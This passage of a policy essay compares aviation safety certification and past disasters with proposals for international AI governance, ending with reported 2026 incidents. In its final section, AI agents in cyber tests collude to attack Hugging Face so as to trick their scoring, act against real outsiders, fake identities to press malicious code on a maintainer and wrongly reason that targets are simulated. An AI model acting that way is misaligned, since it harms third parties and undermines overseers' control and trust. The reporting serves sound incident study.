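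The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses it systematically. Under the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, a small team usually spends about a week with a foreign regulator and checks it against ICAO's standards. The FAA puts countries that meet the standards in Category 1 and countries that fail in even one of eight areas in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing US flights but can't add any, and those without US flights can't start. The rating applies to the whole country, so these limits apply even to a well-run airline.

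Governments take these ratings seriously. FAA staff recently finished a five-day assessment in Kazakhstan. *FAA Completes Safety Audit of Kazakhstan Aviation System* (Comoglio, 2026) describes it as a key step towards Air Astana flights to the United States. Mexico gave its regulator more money and 100 new staff to avoid a downgrade, according to *FAA-Herabstufung* on the German aviation site airliners.de.

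The European Union goes further and bans airlines. Its June 2026 list covered 154 airlines, including 126 from 16 countries with inadequate oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update*. The same update took every Kyrgyz airline off the list. The European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) credits the country with 20 years of progress. This suggests that market pressure can work but may take a long time.

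The pressure works because an airline that can't open a route to New York will lobby its own government for a better regulator. The country imposing the ban loses relatively little, since passengers can usually take another airline.

A downgrade stops putting pressure on a country once it has no access left to lose. When the FAA moved Russia to Category 2 in 2022, sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine had already closed American airspace to Russian aircraft. ch-aviation's *FAA downgrades Russia safety rating to Category 2* called the effect on new routes "moot". Russia kept flying hundreds of foreign-owned aircraft that leasing companies wanted back, and 22 Russian airlines are still on the European list of banned airlines.

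### Learning from crashes and near misses

Aviation's rules have also improved through accidents. On 30 June 1956 a TWA Super Constellation and a United Airlines DC-7 collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. The planes had left Los Angeles three minutes apart and were in uncontrolled airspace, where pilots had to look out for other aircraft themselves. A controller had information that both expected to cross the same line at the same time and altitude, but the rules did not require him to warn them.

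American investigators concluded that the pilots had not seen each other in time, and pointed to a lack of equipment and staff for traffic control. Congress paid for more radar and controllers. In 1958, after two more collisions between airliners and military jets, it passed the Federal Aviation Act, which created a single agency to manage civil and military use of airspace. Officials had begun planning for crowded skies before the Grand Canyon crash, so the disaster probably sped up reform rather than starting it. The crash also changed the law in only one country, and ICAO had already been operating for years.

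Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention sets the international rules for investigating accidents. The country where a crash happens normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft can send representatives. Investigators must be independent, and their purpose is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. They should send a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within a year if possible. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. It is separate from the FAA and can criticise the FAA's part in them.

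Independent investigators can still disagree. When Ethiopia published its final report on a 2019 crash of a Boeing aircraft, the US National Transportation Safety Board complained that the report left out its comments on the crew's performance, and published those comments separately. Because both documents are public, other regulators can at least compare the evidence.

Investigators can also learn from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a Virginia mountain, killing 92 people. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain six weeks earlier after misunderstanding the same approach instructions. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. In 1976 the United States opened a confidential reporting system, run by NASA so that pilots would not have to report mistakes to the regulator that could punish them. Pilots who report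 an unintentional violation promptly can usually avoid a penalty.

Reports are useful only if someone acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records of more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners there in just over three years. Safety gaps remained 21 months after the collision, including an unresolved conflict over required route altitudes, according to AIN's *Task Group* (2026).

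### The 737 MAX

Two crashes exposed a weakness in mutual recognition. A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. Together, the crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. It relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes a sensor gave false readings, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control. Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manual.

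The FAA had certified the aircraft in 2017 after delegating much of the checking to Boeing employees, as American law allowed. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials responsible did not fully understand the change. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system, although a jury later acquitted the only one to stand trial. Regulators elsewhere had reviewed parts of the design but relied heavily on the FAA's work, so the safety of passengers in Indonesia and Ethiopia depended largely on checks by the FAA and Boeing.

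An ICAO audit would probably not have caught this failure. It checks whether a country has suitable laws, trained staff and proper procedures, and the FAA had all of these. The failure occurred because particular officials did not understand one piece of software well enough.

After the second crash, other regulators stopped deferring to the FAA. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019 and the European Union did so the next day, while the FAA was still defending it. The United States followed on 13 March. European regulators then did their own review and cleared the aircraft about two months after the FAA did. Even the world's leading aviation power could not make other countries keep accepting its certificate, but they refused only after two crashes.

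### Certifying countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed attempt to apply this approach to AI. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or models. The organization would write minimum standards and check whether each country had adopted them in law and could enforce them.

As one possible set of standards, they suggest that each country license:

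- the development and release of models trained with more than about 10^24 operations;
- the companies that train models above a set amount of compute;
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

A developer would have to tell its national regulator in advance what it planned to train, with which data and on which hardware. The developer or an outside tester would then evaluate the risks. Data-centre operators would have to account for the chips they bought and refuse to serve unlicensed developers. The threshold number of training operations is now far below what frontier models use, and Trager and colleagues expected governments to adjust it as training methods improved.

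Members would enforce the rules through trade. They would refuse AI products from uncertified countries, along with other goods whose makers had used AI from those countries, and could also refuse to export specialised chips there. In the stronger version of the plan, a country would have to write these restrictions into its own law to be certified. Punishing violators takes effort, and governments are normally tempted to leave it to others, but under this version a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own certificate.

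Countries without the money or expertise to run a regulator could ask the organization to monitor their companies. Trager and colleagues point to Kyrgyzstan, where experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials after an ICAO audit in 2016.

They offer two kinds of evidence that such a system could work. One is a study of international treaties, which found that those with trade provisions were much more likely to achieve their aims. The other is aviation's safety record. Accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite a many-thousandfold rise in passengers. ICAO contributed to this improvement, but so did jet engines, radar, better training and manufacturers' fear of losing customers. The treaty evidence is more relevant, though governments may attach trade provisions mainly to agreements they already intend to keep.

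### Would the largest producers accept audits?

The United States has let ICAO audit the FAA. The trade publication The Air Current, which reviewed an internal FAA meeting, reported that the auditors found no significant safety concerns. American airlines need to land abroad, so the United States benefits from a system in which every country submits to audits. ICAO's auditors can also check whether the FAA employs qualified engineers without seeing Boeing's confidential designs.

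Trager and colleagues try to preserve that second advantage. National regulators would examine the developers and act as a "firewall", so that the international organization saw as few technical secrets as possible. Some secrets might still get out through the standards. If a company found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, the organization would need to know about it to set a sensible threshold, but the information would also be valuable to rivals. They suggest confidential briefings, like those intelligence services give the IAEA, but doubt that these would fully solve the problem.

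The 737 MAX case suggests that the firewall has a drawback. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that a few private companies have most of the expertise needed to write AI standards. National regulators would be tempted to rely on those companies' own tests, much as the FAA relied on Boeing's. An international auditor who saw only a regulator's procedures could easily give the regulator a good score. Letting the auditor repeat some tests on the models would be a better check, but would also bring back the secrecy problem the firewall is meant to avoid.

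A government might accept these audits if it would lose something by refusing. The obvious loss for the United States would be foreign customers. The grounding of the MAX shows that other countries can shut out a major American product when they are frightened enough, but airlines could fly other aircraft while the MAX was grounded. A country that refused American AI models might have to cut off its banks, hospitals and software companies from tools they use every day, and the best replacements might come from another uncertified country.

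American AI developers depend on Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory, which in theory gives those countries some power over the United States. But their governments seem very unlikely to cut off American companies over a failed audit, because Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection and ASML, which makes the Dutch machines, uses American parts.

China has a different reason to refuse. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so threatening to withhold them has become much less effective, as happened with Russia's airlines. An offer to restore access might work better than a threat. But Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for buying sensitive technology, so China could open its regulator to foreign auditors, pass the audit, and still not get the chips.

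Import bans would also be harder to apply than landing bans because, as Trager and colleagues accept, governments find software harder to control than physical goods. A customs officer looking at a car cannot tell whether its designers used an uncertified model, and a downloaded open-weight model may have no seller for the authorities to pursue. The bans would work best against large companies that sell under their own names.

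Like the Chicago Convention, the proposal covers only civilian technology, which leaves military use as another gap. Trager and colleagues argue that civilian rules are easier to achieve and would influence military systems indirectly, since armed forces often build on civilian technology. But a government could still move its most sensitive AI work into a state project, where the licensing rules would not apply.

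Trager and colleagues recognise that the great powers' interests diverge more on AI than on aviation. They suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, and perhaps starting with a smaller group of willing states. They warn that if a key market left the stronger version of the agreement, others might follow until little of it remained.

The threat of exclusion would work much better on smaller producers. A country that hosts data centres but imports its chips and sells most of its services abroad would have good reason to accept an audit, just as Kazakhstan does when its airline wants to fly to the United States. If the United States and China both joined, nearly every other government would have a similar reason to accept audits, to keep access to their markets and suppliers, but the proposal has no comparable way to make the two countries join.

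## Does regulation need a catastrophe? Evidence from past disasters

Trade pressure might bring most countries into an AI agency, but it would probably not work on the United States or China. Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis could. The case for expecting good rules after a disaster needs four premises:

1. Cooperation on AI is deadlocked.
2. Disasters break deadlocks of this kind.
3. An AI disaster would be visible, investigators could trace its cause, and the world would survive it.
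4. The rules that followed would be good ones.

Any of these premises could be false while the others are true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance that all four are true at about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The claim that *only* a disaster will produce rules also requires that nothing else breaks such deadlocks.

### How firm is the deadlock?

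The American and Chinese objections to a treaty are the main evidence for the first premise. The Chatham House paper adds that companies far outspend governments. Industry estimates put this year's capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $527 billion. The European Union set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, and Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, less than the major developers spend in a week. An inspectorate doesn't need to match the budget of the industry it inspects, but it does need enough staff and computing power to test models itself. Most regulators don't have them, so they rely on what developers tell them.

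UN negotiators usually work by consensus, which tends to produce texts weak enough for everyone to sign. Governments also disagree about basic facts, including what current AI systems can do, and limits are hard to negotiate when one side doesn't believe in the danger.

The companies' position has shifted since the paper came out in March 2026. The historian Garton Ash (2026) reports in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* that by August more than a thousand insiders at frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed an open letter asking for a deliberate slowdown. In *AIpocalypse Now*, Ferguson (2026), also a historian, quotes Amodei's requests for outside evaluators inside the leading companies and for coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Commercial resistance to rules therefore looks weaker than Wilkinson and colleagues assumed.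 But the letter doesn't change China's refusal to let outsiders examine model weights, so the deadlock over binding limits with inspections seems real. It is less clear that governments are deadlocked over lighter rules, such as a duty to report incidents.

### How disasters change policy

Political scientists call a shock that draws attention to a problem a "focusing event", a term John Kingdon coined in 1984. In his account, governments act when people recognise a problem, somebody has a solution ready and the political mood is favourable, all at the same time. A disaster mainly helps people recognise the problem.

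Thomas Birkland later defined the idea precisely enough to study it, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his definition. The event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must do harm, or reveal that harm is possible, and the harm must fall on a definable place or group. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get. His definition doesn't require a catastrophe, so a frightening near miss could qualify.

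*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents. Most of the events changed which issues dominated debate in their field. They could also spur interest groups into action, with some trying to widen public concern and others trying to contain it.

More attention doesn't always lead to new law. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. School shootings in the United States also get enormous attention but seldom change policy. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on very divisive issues, every side promotes its own account of the problem and tries to crowd out the others. The same could easily happen with AI. After an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, some people would blame the developer and others the attackers. A third group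 would say the country needed better AI to defend itself and call for faster development.

A single event is often not enough to prompt reform. Research that DeLeo and colleagues cite suggests that opportunities usually open after several similar events, as experience builds up. They also warn against counting every new law as a lesson learned, because many laws passed after disasters just give more money to existing programmes.

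Much of this research concerns the United States, where one legislature can act alone. A treaty requires several governments to be alarmed at the same time, ideally by the same risk.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

Wilkinson and colleagues apply the idea to international rules. In the Chatham House case studies, they name four factors that decide whether a crisis produces anything useful:

- Framing: people understand the event as a shared danger, not as one country's or company's mistake.
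- Legitimate authority: somebody whom others recognise as entitled to decide can act quickly.
- Existing pathways: there are already laws, forums or emergency procedures through which to act.
- Aligned incentives: enough of the important players gain from keeping the new rules after the alarm fades.

Chernobyl is one of the main examples. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after monitors at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. The IAEA called a special session of its General Conference, where delegates adopted two treaties on 26 September.

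The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* requires governments to tell other countries about any accident that could spread dangerous radiation across a border. It came into force only a month after it was adopted and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. Under the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, governments list the experts and equipment they could lend in an emergency, but each decides for itself whether to help when another country asks.

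The IAEA made this speed possible. It already had members and a place to meet, and negotiators could work from the voluntary guidelines it had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The treaties also required very little, and neither contained a rule about how to build or run a reactor. The Convention on Nuclear Safety addressed that subject only in 1994. *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015) describes the convention as binding but without specific technical benchmarks. Members review one another's safety reports every three years, but nobody can force a member to fix the problems reviewers find.

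In 2010 Japan told the other members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety that it was complying with the convention. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan appears to have been falling short of the convention's requirements on the independence of its regulator and the siting of its plants.

Fukushima and Chernobyl are the only accidents to get the highest rating on the international severity scale, but Fukushima changed international law much less. Soon after the accident, Russia and Switzerland proposed making the IAEA's safety standards and expert reviews compulsory. The United States, China and India refused, calling this an intrusion on their sovereignty. In December 2013 Switzerland proposed a narrower amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. It would have required new plants, and improvements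 to existing ones, to be designed to avoid long-term contamination of the surrounding land.

Hibbs explains that countries with old reactors, above all the United States, feared they would have to shut them. Reactor makers also lobbied their governments, because each design met safety targets in a different way and a badly worded rule could favour a competitor. The convention's members met in Vienna on 9 February 2015 and gave up on the amendment. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), they adopted a declaration instead, calling for "reasonably practicable" improvements to existing plants. The declaration is not binding. Switzerland's top nuclear safety official, quoted in Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, said the goal of improving safety worldwide had not been achieved without the large nuclear countries.

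By the first three of the four factors, Fukushima should have been about as likely as Chernobyl to produce new international rules. The danger was obvious, the experts were respected, and the IAEA was available both times. The big difference was cost. A promise to report accidents requires almost nothing of a government until it has one, whereas the Swiss amendment might have closed working power stations. If AI follows the same pattern, a disaster might quickly lead to a treaty on reporting incidents, but limits on training would be much harder to agree on because these would leave companies with expensive data centres they could not fully use.

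### The financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19

The financial crisis of 2007–08 is Wilkinson and colleagues' best example. G20 leaders began meeting in November 2008. The following April they turned the Financial Stability Forum, a ten-year-old coordinating group, into the Financial Stability Board, with more members and a wider remit. In December 2010 the Basel Committee, where bank regulators agree common standards, published Basel III, which raised the capital that banks must hold to absorb losses. Regulators now also score the largest international banks, and any bank above a certain score must hold extra capital and accept closer supervision.

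The Basel Committee has no legal power, and its standards are not a treaty. Each country writes them into its own law, sometimes years late. An AI agency might work in a similar way, with technical committees agreeing on standards that national regulators then adopt.

The Chatham House explanation is that every major economy suffered at the same time, experts understood how the panic was spreading, and central banks could act without long debates. The first point is overstated, since Canada and China had no wave of bank failures and still adopted the new standards. China also gained a seat on the Basel Committee in 2009, which gave it a say in the rules, while many poorer countries had little.

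WannaCry led to much less. In May 2017 this ransomware, a program that locks files and demands payment, reached more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. By the first evening, an independent researcher had stopped it from spreading by buying a domain name. It locked files at over a third of the trusts that run hospitals and other services for Britain's National Health Service. The attack cost the health service £92 million and the world around $8 billion. Investigators later blamed a group linked to North Korea.

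Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterward. There was almost no international response, because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the attack with clarifying that hospitals are off limits, but criminals have continued to attack them. The problem was also easy to fix, which probably mattered. Organisations could protect themselves by installing an update Microsoft had released two months earlier, so they had little need for a treaty.

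COVID-19 was far worse than the other three disasters. Governments have recorded more than seven million deaths, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. The World Health Organization declared an emergency in January 2020 but could not make anyone follow its advice. Governments competed for vaccines and argued about the virus's origin. The organisation's members did not adopt a Pandemic Agreement until May 2025, and its provisions on vaccine sharing and funding are weak or voluntary.

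Scholars disagree on whether the COVID-19 pandemic was a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues think it arrived too gradually and affected too many places to fit Birkland's definition. They counted mentions of disease outbreaks in the *New York Times* and in the record of debates in Congress since 1995. COVID-19 had a very large effect on both, but by early 2021 they saw little sign that the government had learned lessons it could use against similar hazards. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* calls the pandemic a prime example of a focusing event, accompanied by widespread misinformation and political polarisation. Either way, the number of deaths was a poor predictor of how much international law would follow.

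Wilkinson and colleagues' four factors fit these cases reasonably well, but with four factors and only three detailed case studies, almost any outcome can be explained afterward. The paper's lessons section also changes the list somewhat, treating harm to all the major powers and agreement on the facts as separate conditions. Cases outside their sample are more informative. Fukushima had every factor except the right incentives. In 1946 diplomats faced a terrifying shared danger and had a new UN commission, but the two main governments wanted opposite things. Both cases suggest that incentives matter more than the other three factors, though preparation can do the least to change them.

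### Disasters without rules, and rules without disasters

Anyone who starts from today's safety rules and looks back for their causes will find many disasters but miss the ones that led to no rules. Wilkinson and colleagues partly avoid this mistake by including COVID-19. But every case they study in detail is a crisis, so their evidence can't show how often governments reach agreement without one.

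A fairer test needs all four combinations.

| | International rules followed | Little or nothing binding followed |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | Sinking of the *Titanic*, 1912 (first convention on safety at sea, 1914); Chernobyl, 1986; financial crisis, 2007–08 | Bhopal gas leak, 1984; Fukushima, 2011; WannaCry, 2017; COVID-19 (a late and weak agreement) |
| No disaster | Chicago Convention, 1944; Antarctic Treaty, 1959; Outer Space Treaty, 1967; treaty cutting medium-range missiles, 1987; ban on blinding laser weapons, 1995; Kigali Amendment, 2016 | Anti-satellite missile tests; solar geoengineering; frontier AI so far |

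Some entries are debatable. The first convention on safety at sea never fully took effect, because the First World War began before it was due to enter into force. A 1993 convention on industrial accidents did follow Bhopal, but few countries joined it.

These examples are hand-picked, so counting them would prove nothing. We would need a complete list of cases to compare the share of disasters that led to rules with the share of similar problems that got rules without a disaster. The bottom right-hand cell could never be complete, because there are countless dangers on which nobody has agreed anything. The systematic studies by Birkland and by DeLeo and colleagues don't provide this comparison, because they measure attention and policy in the United States and don't count treaties.

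Even so, Fukushima and COVID-19 show that a disaster isn't enough, and the cases in the bottom left-hand cell of the table show that it isn't always necessary.

A defender of the second premise could reply that the agreements in that cell were easy. Governments promised in the Outer Space Treaty not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, but missiles on the ground were cheaper and more accurate. Few armies had invested much in blinding lasers before they were banned. The Chicago Convention gave every member something useful immediately. Frontier AI is different because the leading governments think it will bring them great wealth and military power.

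In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, although nobody had ever fired one of these missiles in a war. They scrapped 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors into their bases. The main change beforehand was in Moscow, where Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985 and wanted to reduce the cost of the arms race. Chernobyl may also have influenced him, which makes the example less clear-cut. Still, it suggests that a new leader with different priorities can sometimes break a deadlock that would otherwise seem to need a catastrophe.

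Wilkinson and colleagues' own example of a treaty drafted in advance also belongs in the no-disaster row. American officials led the drafting of an amendment to phase down HFCs, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. The text was ready for years before governments agreed on it in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016, without needing a refrigerant disaster first.

So the second premise is true in a weaker form. Disasters sometimes break deadlocks, most easily when the proposed rules are cheap, but expensive rules are rare with or without a disaster.

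### An attack, an accident or a loss of control

People also survived past disasters and could study what went wrong, which may not be true of future ones. To prompt regulation, an AI disaster would have to be bad enough to frighten the American and Chinese governments but not so bad that nobody could recover, and its cause would have to be clear.

Hiroshima was easy to attribute because President Truman announced sixteen hours later that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb. An AI-assisted attack might be much harder to trace, since the attackers would usually want to hide and might have used a downloaded model. Even if investigators found them, governments could treat the attack as an ordinary crime or act of war in which AI happened to be the tool. If the attack worked well, some governments would want the same capability.

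An accident like Chernobyl is more likely to produce cooperation because it doesn't show governments a weapon worth copying. But it can also give other countries an excuse not to act. Western officials could point out that their countries didn't use the Soviet reactor design, and American officials could say something similar after an accident with a Chinese AI model.

Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, has compared a possible AI accident to the *Hindenburg*, the German airship that caught fire while landing in New Jersey in May 1937. The fire killed 36 people in front of news cameras and destroyed public confidence in passenger airships. Passenger airship travel ended without a treaty because travellers could use ships and, increasingly, aeroplanes. Customers might abandon one AI company after a similar disaster, but they would probably move to its competitors. Businesses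 that depend on AI would find it much harder to give up the technology altogether.

Losing control of an AI system could be very different from past disasters. A former British defence secretary points out in the RUSI commentary that a nuclear weapon can't improve itself, copy itself or resist being switched off, and says a superintelligent system could do all three. If people permanently lost control of such a system, they would have no chance to learn from the mistake and write better rules. The loss of control could also be smaller. For example, engineers might shut down a system after finding that it had copied itself to a few hundred servers. Governments could learn a lot from such an incident with fairly little harm done, but they might also see it as a technical problem that the engineers had already solved.

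A forum post, *AI Hiroshima (Does A Vivid Example Of Destruction Forestall Apocalypse?)*, asks whether a survivable AI disaster would improve humanity's chances, while stressing that this is not a proposal. The post imagines survivors of advanced AI looking back and asks whether they would find an event like Hiroshima in their past. They might, but their history would be a biased sample, because worlds where the first big disaster killed everyone would have no survivors to look back.

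The harm from AI may not come in a single disaster. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, argues that the dangers are more like nuclear winter, the long global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, than the sudden destruction of nuclear war. If AI slowly weakened institutions or made fraud too hard to police, the statistics would be worrying, but no single event would make the problem obvious to everyone. Climate change has followed roughly this pattern, and governments' commitments have not matched the scale of the problem.

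Investigators would also need evidence that they often don't have now. Suppose payments fail for a day at banks in three countries that all use the same AI model. The cause could be the model, an attack on it or an ordinary software fault, and the developer might be the only one with the logs. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that organisations define, monitor and report AI incidents inconsistently, which makes the incidents hard to compare. Governments could spend months arguing about whether the payment failure was an AI disaster, while the public lost interest.

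The third premise is therefore the weakest of the four. It might hold for a large, well-documented accident, especially one that hurt several powerful countries. It would be doubtful for an attack by unknown people and false for an irreversible loss of control.

### Garton Ash's objection

Garton Ash thinks even the Chatham House paper's prediction is too optimistic. In his essay of 23 August 2026, he puts the chance of some AI disaster above 90%. He also quotes Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, who expected a very significant event affecting critical infrastructure, probably within four to six months. But he fears that even an AI Hiroshima would not unite people enough to control the danger.

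His main reason is that AI companies compete for profit and the United States and China compete for power, and a disaster would not stop either contest. He notes that a handful of states tightly controlled the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are building frontier AI. He also thinks AI systems will seek power, because it is useful for almost any goal, and so may work against governments' attempts to restrain them.

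The race for the bomb after Hiroshima supports Garton Ash's argument, but the argument works better for an attack than for an accident. A serious accident would show both governments what they could lose by rushing, so it might reduce the competition he worries about. The hotline and test ban that followed the Cuban missile crisis fit this idea, because the crisis alarmed Washington and Moscow without giving either a new weapon to copy. But both kept building missiles for decades, so Garton Ash could reasonably answer that the rivalry survived.

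### Rules written in a hurry

Governments that act after a disaster may still choose badly. Ferguson, writing about the current enthusiasm for slowing AI down, says that when everyone begins talking about an issue, the probability of rational decisions usually falls to zero. He is exaggerating, since bank regulators wrote Basel III during an uproar and most banks now have larger reserves because of it. But alarm pushes officials towards visible action. Germany closed eight reactors within months of Fukushima, although none of them was at risk of a comparable tsunami.

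Rules made after a disaster also tend to address the problems that disaster exposed. The Soviet Union was widely criticized for its silence after Chernobyl, and the first treaty that followed covered notification of nuclear accidents. If the first big AI disaster were an engineered disease, governments would probably restrict who could use certain models for biology. Those rules might do nothing about faulty AI in a power grid. Rushed negotiations are also likely to leave out countries without much influence, as happened after the 2008 financial crisis.

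Wilkinson and colleagues had an answer to much of this before Garton Ash wrote. They don't claim that crises produce good rules by themselves, and they call their approach "second-best" to agreeing in advance. In their view the outcome depends heavily on what governments and companies have prepared. The Chatham House recommendations include:

- draft treaties with the main duties already settled, and separate modules that negotiators can add or drop to suit the crisis;
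- agreed "red lines" that trigger set procedures when somebody crosses them;
- emergency powers for governments to demand data or temporarily restrict an AI system, under defined conditions and with judicial limits;
- shutdown switches, and "circuit breakers" that interrupt a model when it starts producing dangerous output;
- international teams of technical experts, and emergency lines between governments;
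- joint investigations, and exercises in which officials practise explaining a crisis to the public.

Countries and companies could do much of this without waiting for the United States and China to agree. Joint investigations would especially help with the third premise, because they would make it harder for governments to argue over the cause, as they did with COVID-19.

The triggers need careful design, because a threshold based on one event's severity can miss a pattern of smaller incidents. A faulty medical model might make errors in a thousand hospitals, each too minor to report. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), which tests possible criteria against real incidents, points to European financial rules that count incidents together when they share a root cause. It also discusses near-miss reporting and triggers that apply before anyone is harmed.

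The draft treaties are the hardest item on the list. Wilkinson and colleagues say that governments must agree on the main obligations, and broadly on enforcement, while the text is still a draft. If the United States and China could do that, they would already have resolved much of their deadlock. The best argument for drafting anyway is that diplomats can discuss wording more freely when nobody has to sign, as they did in informal talks before Kigali. But a detailed draft is no use if governments won't adopt it, as happened with the atomic plan of 1946. It would make sense to start with a draft on reporting AI incidents, which would require little of either government, and to expect much longer negotiations over limits on training.

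## The AI incidents of 2026 and what governments did next

Two incidents in July 2026 are a small test of whether governments need a catastrophe before they make rules for AI. In both, AI agents assigned a cybersecurity exercise attacked people or organisations outside it. The damage was small and investigators have reported no injuries. But a near miss can also be a focusing event, and governments have had almost five months to respond to these two.

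### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July OpenAI began a test of how well its models could exploit security flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that OpenAI had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks. Some of these agents looked for ways to cheat, came across one another and set up a shared message board. Over the next five days about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

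About 700 of those agents joined an attack on the model-sharing website Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it, and less to steal the answers. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they went ahead.

The intruders accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services use to log in, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company found no tampering with the public models but was still checking whether the attack had affected any customer's data. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the break-in to the police.

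At that point Hugging Face didn't know which AI model had attacked it. OpenAI later admitted that the agents were its own, but a criminal or a hostile government would have had no reason to do so. This suggests that investigators may struggle to trace a future AI disaster to its source quickly. The commercial models that Hugging Face first tried to use in its own investigation refused to analyse the attack, because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead, so rules that restricted such models would need an exception for victims investigating an attack.

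Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI let them work at its offices for a total of six days and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. It didn't pay them, but it could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They did not examine how OpenAI ran its own investigation or what it planned to fix. Air-accident investigators have a legal right to this kind of access, but these three needed OpenAI's permission. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

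### The AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident of its own later that month. It ran a cybersecurity challenge for AI agents 122 times, using seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went outside the exercise in nine of its 43 runs.

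In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It invented several identities to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. AISI noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. It found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because a person was alert.

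AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and it had not told them to leave outsiders alone. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often the public version of a model would do this. But the setup probably wasn't the only cause. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

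An international agency that tested models itself could cause the same kind of incident, so it would need very good containment. A government that didn't want its companies' models tested could cite AISI as a reason to refuse.

Other agents had already broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models did so during tests. A contractor's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four, which dated from January 2026. The company found it more than six months later, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. METR has documented 44 incidents of agents from major developers defying their users, escaping tests or faking results. A legal duty to report incidents could not have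 helped with the January case until Anthropic noticed it, so such a duty would work much better if developers also had to search for incidents.

### From the insiders' letter to the UN

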